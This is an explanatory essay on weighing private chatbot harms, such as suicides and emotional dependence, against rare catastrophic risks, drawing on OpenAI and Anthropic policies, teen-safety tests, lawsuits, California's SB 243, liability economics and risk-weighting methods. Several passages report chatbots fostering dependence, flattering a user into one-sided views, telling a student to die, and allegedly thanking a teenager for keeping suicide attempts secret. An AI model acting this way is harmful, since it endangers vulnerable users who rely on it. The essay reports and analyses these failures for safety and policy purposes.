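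Ranking by reach makes sense for campaigns that need an audience to work, but it mostly measures exposure, which is a poor guide to how many people a message changes. A campaign that a million people see may change ten minds, while a chatbot may draw 1,000 lonely users into lasting dependence even though each conversation has an audience of one.

There is no sign that OpenAI uses the scale to compare private failures with public campaigns, though the scale would underweight private failures if it did. For scams, which also reach people one at a time, OpenAI's 2025 reports instead trace how criminals make contact, build excitement or fear, and take the money. The larger gap is that threat reports cover malicious users. If an honest user comes to harm in a conversation with ChatGPT, there is no campaign or criminal to investigate. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework,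 it left that kind of harm to its other safeguards.

### Do single tragedies get too much attention?

People may instead give private failures too much weight when they learn of one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money to save a particular sick child but hardly notice a tax change that would cause a few preventable deaths. With chatbots, people could likewise give more weight to a lawsuit over one teenager's death, which comes with a name, a photograph and a chat log, than to a 1% chance of an attack.

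*Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on this identifiable victim effect. Participants could donate part of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14.

Later research found a much weaker effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no effect. So the identifiable victim effect is weak evidence that the public overrates chatbot deaths. These experiments also studied donations, which are quite different from a company's decisions about which risks to test for.

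News coverage supports the worry more directly, because it is very uneven. Private failures are covered only if a family or a journalist discovers them. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the story appeared around the world although the student was not physically hurt. A company that responded only to famous cases could overreact to one bad conversation and still underweight private failures as a whole.

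### Harm that builds up

Some private harms may occur without a single bad conversation for anyone to discover. In October 2026, Li, Jiang and Liu argued in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work tends to neglect harms that develop through repeated use, a problem they call "trajectory neglect". In their example, a user keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot may keep confirming the same view until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

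Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook such harms. A gradual change leaves no striking event to report. Its cause is hard to identify, since someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already lonely. It is also harder to measure than a bad answer, because researchers have to decide which outcome to follow, for how long and compared with what.

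Li and colleagues argue that private failures get less attention, but they don't measure either the harm or the neglect. Their evidence comes mostly from social media, where the association between use and well-being was positive for some teenagers, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. They say the comparison suggests what to look for in chatbots but doesn't prove that repeated use is harmful. They don't claim that these risks are worse than existential ones.

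Vecchione and colleagues offer some direct evidence of how such changes happen, from interviews with 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Participants reported dependence and one-sided agreement, but they also valued having somewhere cheap and private to talk. The study can't show how common such changes are, because it had only 18 volunteers, all of whom already used chatbots this way.

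## What protects users from harms below the thresholds

OpenAI defends its high threshold for severe harm partly by saying that the rest of its safety work deals with smaller harms. If so, its Preparedness Framework can leave out private failures without OpenAI neglecting them. The argument depends on how well those other safeguards work, and they differ a lot in what triggers them and whom they miss.

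### Tests and harm assessments

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard tests it runs before a release. It was already testing its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the model update it released that month.

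OpenAI has continued this kind of testing. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a mental health benchmark and a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Researchers found that tests published up to 2025 neglected emotional harm. That gap is therefore smaller now, at least at OpenAI.

A bad test result for a harm below the thresholds has less definite consequences than one under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which can hold back a release until safeguards are in place. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a score for emotional reliance that would stop a release, though it has promised that problems with a model's behaviour can block one. Tests also cover only the conversations that testers think of. The security software company Malwarebytes reports in *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* that OpenAI has admitted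 its safeguards become less reliable in longer conversations.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (April 2025) describes a broader method. Staff consider five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to people's autonomy. For each kind, they look at factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect and how long it would last. The method sets no minimum size of harm, so unhealthy attachment to a chatbot can be assessed the same way as a cyberattack. But Anthropic gave no weights for the factors, and outsiders can't tell whether the method has ever led it to prioritize a private failure over a larger public one.

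### Written guidance for the model

During a conversation, the model itself often has to judge whether a reply could do harm. Both companies publish principles for making this judgment and train their models on them.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists factors for the model to weigh, including the probability of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Reversibility is part of severity, which avoids counting it twice. Harm to society at large generally counts as worse than contained harm, but a grave harm to one user still counts.

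The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message, say a thousand of them, and choose the reply that would be the best policy for them all. This avoids rating the risk to one user at a time, but it works only if the model pictures the people likely to send that particular message. At the death rate in case B, the expected number of deaths among a thousand ordinary users is 0.0001 a year, but the risk is much greater among a thousand teenagers who have just mentioned suicide.

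OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and care, neither of which depends on a minimum number of victims. Harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

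The treatment of reversibility is less clear. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a file. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the new version moves the principle on controlling side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which users can override. He regrets the change, though it may make little difference because users could already authorise such actions.

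The new Spec also addresses decisions that users might regret, such as sending an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Such a warning might have helped some of the people in Anthropic's study who sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. It would do less for someone whose judgement the chatbot has already distorted, because they would reject it.

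Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

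### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards. It published the results under the title *ChatGPT for Teens*.

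The testers used more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them after the launch. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 distinct mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave certain kinds of help when testers sent those prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| ChatGPT's response | Before the launch | After the launch |
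|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline, all subjects | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, depression | 63% | 3% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Clinicians judged much of the content sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. But the share of its replies to the crisis prompts that included a question to check whether the user was in immediate danger fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. ChatGPT also kept presenting itself as a friend. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch, although OpenAI's rules for users under 18 warn against encouraging emotional dependence.

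The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* can't show that the teen mode caused the changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The Institute also did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed. It discloses that it takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

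It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five levels. The rating depends on how severe and how likely each harm is, without averaging the scores. For five grave subjects, including suicide and psychosis, ChatGPT had to provide a resource in 95% of the cases that called for one. It fell short on three, and falling short on one is enough for the worst rating on child safety. The rating doesn't depend on how many teenagers might be affected. The method is therefore almost the reverse of OpenAI's threshold, and far more sensitive to private failures.

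### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT for Teens can also notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI's automated systems flag possible acute distress, trained staff review it, and the parent receives a warning that doesn't include the conversation. After the launch, the Institute sent 450 prompts from one 13-year-old's account, and 251 of them called for a crisis resource. It received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating.

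The rate of two alerts in 450 prompts overstates the problem, because a parent needs only one warning about suicide and both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects. The Institute's other experiment is more worrying. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and explicitly described a crisis in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no alerts came. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

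OpenAI disputes the findings. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, linking accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. The Institute found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Only the accounts linked for longer provide evidence about whether OpenAI's system can detect a crisis. Their results count against the system, but the Institute did not report how many of these accounts there were.

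Sending an alert at the first mention of suicide would have drawbacks too. One of the Institute's invented teenagers, Amara, lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Other teenagers might stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else. A high bar for alerts is therefore defensible, but it means this safeguard may not help a teenager in the first serious conversation.

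The alerts reach only parents who have linked an account, and a teenager can unlink one at any time. They also don't cover teenagers who register as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, some stating that the user was 13, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its age prediction. In April 2026, the company announced that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify.

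### Telling the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The policy sets no minimum number of victims, so an imminent and credible threat to one person is enough.

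On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so and only banned the account. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found after the attack.

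OpenAI then made its criteria more flexible and told the Canadian government that it would now refer such an account. By April, its public description of them allowed for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date but may still pose an imminent risk. The description still uses the word "imminent", but about eight months passed between the flagged conversations and the shooting. It is difficult to call an attack that far away imminent, however flexibly staff read the criteria.

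OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Constantin reports, or about one for every 6 million of its 1.2 billion users. This number alone isn't enough to judge whether the threshold is right, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the referrals involved dangerous users or how many dangerous users it missed. OpenAI has promised its first report on preventing violence in early 2027.

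The rule covers only harm to others. In September 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). There are good reasons for this, since sending an armed officer can make a suicidal crisis worse. But it leaves a suicidal adult with the chatbot's replies, a hotline number and perhaps a trusted contact. The same article mentions a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. A human therapist would have had to report the danger she was in.

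### Wrongful-death lawsuits

*Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, objects that nobody can hold OpenAI to promises that OpenAI itself polices. Lawsuits are one way for outsiders to enforce a standard, and people can sue over a single death.

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. According to MarketBeat, Megan Garcia of Florida alleged that one of these chatbots drew her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether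 the chatbot had caused the death.

The best-known suit against OpenAI comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* describes their allegation that he told ChatGPT that only it knew of his suicide attempts, and that it thanked him for his trust. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* still listed the suit among the company's legal troubles. Dozens of other suits are now proceeding alongside it in California.

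Companies facing lawsuits have changed their products before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press at the time, so the lawsuits alone don't explain the changes.

### Companion-chatbot laws

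California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made.

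California's SB 243 has no minimum number of victims. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53, which does not cover incidents with 50 or fewer victims. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum award helps when a harm is real but hard to value in dollars. New York has had a similar law, enforced by its attorney general, since November 2025.

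Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute, working in the San Francisco area, saw no break reminders from ChatGPT in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. This would breach SB 243 only if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, which the law's definition seems broad enough to include, and if separate chats count as one continuing interaction, which is less clear. The law also requires a referral only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so a protocol that complies can still miss someone who is slowly becoming more isolated but never expresses such thoughts.

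### When liability works poorly

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the general problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only to the extent that it expects to pay for the harm it does. Two of his reasons why it might not pay matter most for AI. The harm may exceed what the company owns, or the victims may never sue successfully. A simple version is:

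$$\text{expected payout} = p \times q \times \min(h, W)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *q* is the chance that the victims sue and win, *h* is the size of the harm in dollars and *W* is the company's total wealth.

Case A has a 1% yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the expected harm would be 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A company worth $1 billion could pay at most $1 billion, so its expected payout would be only $10 million a year, even if the victims were certain to win. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on preventing the attack, although society would benefit if it did. A company worth more than $10 billion could pay the full damages, so it would have a financial reason to prevent the attack.

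On the same assumption, the 80 deaths in case B come to $800 million a year, which the largest AI companies could pay. But if only one family in 20 found the conversations, sued and won, the payout would be $40 million. Courts could in principle correct this by awarding 20 times the damages to the families who won, but they would have to know how many families never came forward.

It is also hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that bad replies raise a suicidal user's risk of death by 30%. For every 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, there are now 130. The chatbot caused 30 of them, but nobody can tell which 30, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 30/130, or about 23%. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. On the statistics alone, all 130 families would lose, and the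 company would pay nothing.

Claimants in real cases can use more than statistics. A chat log can show that a chatbot supplied a method or discouraged a teenager from telling his parents, and a jury could reasonably find that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The European Union's revised product liability rules also make proof easier. They cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

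To deter disasters that no company could pay for, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk the company took. This would give companies a reason to prevent case A, but it would not help with case B, where the deaths are not signs of a larger risk.

| Case | Could the company pay? | Would the victims know and sue? | Could they prove it? |
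|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare attack, 1,000 deaths | Only a very large company | Yes | Perhaps, if investigators trace the attackers' use of the AI |
| B: 80 separate chatbot deaths | Yes, if it is large | Only if a family finds the conversations | Often difficult |
| C: false post seen by 50 million | Probably | Rarely, since each viewer loses little | Difficult, except for a person the post defamed |
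| D: 20,000 wrongly refused benefits | Yes, the state could | Yes, since each has a refusal letter | Usually |

Liability works best for case D. A claim for $3,000 may be too small for one person to take to court, but 20,000 people with the same complaint can sue together. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, led to a 2020 settlement worth about A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. The people who lost a flat in the meantime would have a harder case, and some governments limit what citizens can claim from them.

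Shavell's argument supports strict rules before release for case A because the company may be unable to pay afterwards. This is the usual argument for catastrophe frameworks. His argument also applies to case B, where the company could pay but usually no one would ask it to. The other safeguards don't make up for this. Police referral excludes self-harm, and parental alerts miss adults and teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's. The remaining users depend on the chatbot to reply well, which it sometimes fails to do in these conversations.

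## Other ways to weigh harm, and the evidence for them

Counting every death equally ranks case B, the chatbot that contributes to 80 separate deaths a year, above case A, a 1% yearly chance that an attack kills 1,000 people. Ranking them differently requires another way of weighing harm, and engineers, public health researchers, drug regulators and moral philosophers have each developed one.

### Extra weight for large disasters

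Safety engineers can score an event that kills *N* people as *N* to the power *a*, then add up the scores of all the events that might happen:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p_i \times N_i^{a}$$

Here *p* is how often the event happens in a year. If *a* is 1, a thousand deaths count the same whether they happen together or separately, and the score is the expected number of deaths. As an accident gets bigger, a value above 1 makes each death count for more, which is called catastrophe aversion, and a value below 1 makes each death count for less.

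At *a* = 1, case A scores 10 and case B scores 80. At *a* = 2, case A scores 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000, while case B still scores 80, because each of its events kills one person and 1 to any power is 1. The two tie when

$$0.01 \times 1000^{a} = 80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\log 8000}{\log 1000} \approx 1.3$$

At that exponent, 1,000 deaths in one attack count as much as 8,000 separate deaths. Squaring makes them count as much as a million. A larger disaster ranks as the worse harm with less aversion. If the attack killed a million people and had a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll would still be 10 deaths a year, but the two harms would tie at an exponent of about 1.15.

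The result also depends on what counts as one event. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define a catastrophe as a bunching of deaths but don't specify whether the deaths must share a cause, time or place. The 80 deaths a year in case B all come from one chatbot, so an analyst could count each year's deaths as one event. Case B would then score 6,400 at *a* = 2, and the tie would move up to about *a* = 1.8.

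### Group-risk limits in industry

Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites use a similar idea to set limits. They plot how often a site is likely to have an accident that kills *N* or more people, on a graph called an FN curve, and compare the curve with a line marking the worst risk they will tolerate. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of the line shows how much extra weight large accidents get. A slope of −1 gives them no extra weight, because an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, it has to be 100 times as rare.

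In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of chemical sites that is now withdrawn, assumes that this point lies on a line with a slope of −1. The traditional Dutch guideline has a slope of −2 and starts at 10 deaths.

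| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance on the British line | Highest yearly chance on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British one for accidents that kill 10 people and 10,000 times stricter for those that kill 1,000. *Societal risk criteria*, from the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, describes the Dutch criterion as so restrictive that its merits are open to question. By contrast, HSE's guide for chemical sites told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because recent research had questioned the use of a mathematical formula to give large accidents extra weight.

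Case A's 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is 1,000 times the British limit and 10 million times the Dutch one. That comparison is a little unfair, because the limits apply to one industrial site and the attack could come from anywhere. Case B doesn't appear on the Dutch graph, because none of its events kills 10 people. A regulator who looked only at group risk would therefore miss the chatbot, which California's single-incident rule also doesn't cover.

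Another weakness of limit lines is that a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however far below the line the rest of the curve is. Rheinberger and Treich note that this amounts to judging every policy by its worst point. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) takes up the same problem. For example, suppose a plant's only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 100,000. The plant fails the British test by 10%, with an expected toll of 0.011 deaths a year. A plant that stays 10% below the line for every size of accident from one death to 1,000 passes, although its expected toll is about 0.067 deaths a year, six times as many.

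### Does the public want this?

Officials who give large accidents extra weight often say they are reflecting what the public wants. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, points out that many agencies adopted this weighting without evidence that ordinary people want it.

Most of the later evidence is against catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to make choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred a rare large accident to the same number of deaths spread over many small ones, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

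Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% chose to prevent the large accidents. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent the small accidents, about 40% the large ones, and the rest had no preference.

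Studies that found catastrophe aversion tended to be unusual. One surveyed 22 senior French officials, who were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. Another asked about nuclear power, which people dread more than road traffic. A third asked whether society should sacrifice one person to save 99 others or let all 100 face a 1% chance of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the sacrifice, but in a later version 42 out of 53 chose the gamble.

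Wording can reverse the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble between saving everyone and saving no one, with the same expected number of deaths. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When they were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result. A preference that depends this much on wording is a weak basis for a public rule.

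Some people may also have been answering a question about fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 participants how to distribute a serum among 100 islanders at risk from a disease. It could give everyone a little protection or give half of them more, and the expected number of deaths was the same either way. All but one participant shared the serum equally, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. Sharing it equally makes the number of deaths slightly less predictable, so it counts as accepting catastrophe, but probably few participants thought of it that way.

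The studies therefore give little support to an exponent of 1.3 or more. Rheinberger's estimate, from choices about road accidents, was 0.84. With that exponent, case B scores about 24 times as much as case A. But the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of how people would weigh the end of a country. Sunstein compared 200 certain deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. He would deal with the second risk first, because he thinks losing most of the US population would do more than a million times as much damage to society as losing 200 people.

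Another option is to abandon the exponent altogether. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that no function of the number of deaths can adequately measure an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. Private failures can be signals too. A death after a chatbot conversation is a sign that the same model may be giving similar replies to many other users, whereas a death on a staircase is almost no evidence about other staircases.

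### Adding up years of healthy life

Counting deaths leaves out people who are hurt but survive, and it treats a death at 15 the same as one at 85. Public health researchers get around both problems with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life:

$$\text{DALYs} = (\text{deaths} \times \text{years of life lost}) + (\text{cases} \times \text{disability weight} \times \text{duration})$$

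A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers set the weights by describing two people's conditions to members of the public and asking which person is healthier. Moderate depression has a weight of about 0.4, so a year of it counts as 0.4 DALYs. Mild anxiety has a weight of 0.03.

If each death means the loss of 40 years of life, case A causes 10 × 40, or 400 DALYs a year, and case B causes 3,200. The total for case D, in which 20,000 people were wrongly refused benefits, depends on how many became ill. If one in five had moderate depression for the whole six months, the total would be 4,000 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 800 DALYs. Case D would then rank above case A, though both figures depend on invented inputs. It would match case B only if 80% of the claimants became depressed. For case C, the false post, the total would be about 41 DALYs if 1% of its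 50 million viewers felt mildly anxious for a day.

Measuring harm in DALYs can also reveal harm that a count of deaths would miss. If the chatbot in case B made one user in 1,000 moderately depressed for a month, it would affect 800,000 people and cause about 26,700 DALYs, more than eight times the loss from the deaths. Nobody has shown that any chatbot does this, but a company that investigated only deaths wouldn't find out if its chatbot did.

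DALYs measure health, so they leave out much of the harm in cases C and D. A claimant who loses her flat without becoming ill adds no DALYs, and neither does a voter who stays at home because of a false post. Another problem is that many very small harms can equal or outweigh a death. If a billion people each felt mildly anxious for one minute, the total would be about 57 DALYs, compared with 40 for a death.

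The measure also includes some value judgements. Until 2010, the main global estimates discounted future years of life by 3% for each year of delay, so a death 40 years early would count as a loss of only about 23 years. Medical evidence could not show whether that discount was right.

### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why the total burden can come mostly from people who seem safe. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, used births of children with Down's syndrome as an example:

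| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 30 to 34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20% |
| 35 to 39 | 3.7 | 5% | 16% |
| 40 and over | 13 to 35 | 1% | 13% |

Mothers over 40 had at least about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, but the younger mothers had about four times as many affected babies because there were so many more of them. Rose concluded that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk. He used the term "prevention paradox" for the related consequence that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part.

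Later research found the same pattern elsewhere. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a group of people for 29 years and found that most dementia cases arose among those at normal risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies the idea to suicide. But the pattern is not universal. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient if many cases arise in it.

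For chatbots, the difference affects which safeguards to build first. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If those users were 50 times as likely as other users to die because of the chatbot, they would account for only about 7% of the deaths, or five or six of the 80 in case B. They would account for half only if their risk were about 670 times that of other users.

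That would favour changes that affect every conversation, such as making a model less inclined to flatter, over hotline messages that appear only after a user mentions suicide. But a harmful reply about suicide probably matters far more to someone already planning it, so a ratio of 670 is possible. A company could investigate this by checking how many of the users who died had shown explicit signs beforehand.

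Rose also warned that a measure applied to everyone can do more harm than good, since a small risk can outweigh a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one person in 1,000 a year. A badly designed change to the replies that 800 million people receive could also do more harm than good, even if the risk to each person were small.

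### A limit on risk per user

Drug regulators look closely at how often a medicine kills the people who take it. For a product, the rate is

$$\text{risk per user} = \frac{\text{deaths caused in a year}}{\text{number of users}}$$

In August 2001, the drug company Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol medicine that could cause fatal muscle breakdown. Doctors in the United States had reported 31 such deaths in about 9.8 million prescriptions, or roughly three per million. The reported rates for similar drugs were less than a tenth of that. If each prescription covered a month, cerivastatin's rate was about 38 reported deaths per million patients a year. The chatbot in case B contributes to 0.1 deaths per million users a year, a rate about 380 times lower.

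Regulators accept a higher death rate from a cancer drug than from a headache drug. Cerivastatin had no chance of staying on the market, partly because patients could switch to a safer drug that did the same job. A regulator who treated chatbots the same way would ask whether another chatbot offered the same benefits with fewer deaths. If one did, even a rate of 0.1 deaths per million would be hard to defend.

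Industrial safety has explicit limits on the risk to each person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit of tolerable risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for the public. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The average user of the chatbot in case B faces a risk of one in 10 million, which is well within that range.

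Some groups may face a much greater risk than the average. Cerivastatin was most dangerous to patients on the highest dose and those who also took another cholesterol drug, gemfibrozil. If all 80 deaths in case B were among users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and the same 1.2 million users showed these signs every week, their risk would be 67 per million a year, higher than cerivastatin's. If a different 1.2 million users showed them each week, the group would total about 62 million and its risk would be 1.3 per million. Both risks would be above HSE's acceptable zone.

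A limit on the risk to each user prevents a company from using a product's benefits to everyone else to justify exposing a small group to serious danger. But the limit ignores the number of users. A companion app that killed one in 10,000 of its 100,000 users each year would cause 10 deaths a year. Its risk per user would be 1,000 times that of the chatbot in case B, which contributes to eight times as many deaths.

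The method also doesn't fit case A very well, because the victims of an attack are not users and may get nothing from the AI system. If the attack could strike anyone in a country of 50 million people, each would have a one in 5 million yearly risk of dying in it, twice the risk to a user in case B. In a country of 100 million, the two risks would be equal, even though the number of deaths would be the same as in the smaller country.

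### Priority for the worst-off person

All these methods add harms together or average them, which some philosophers think is a mistake when the harms are very unequal. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes the best-known example, from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the station waits an hour for the match to finish, but he will suffer the whole time.

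Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. In his theory, called contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person's objection is considered separately. No viewer's annoyance comes close to Jones's pain, and the viewers' objections can't be added together to outweigh his. Bertram doubts that the example captures most people's moral convictions, and suggests that plenty of football fans would wait.

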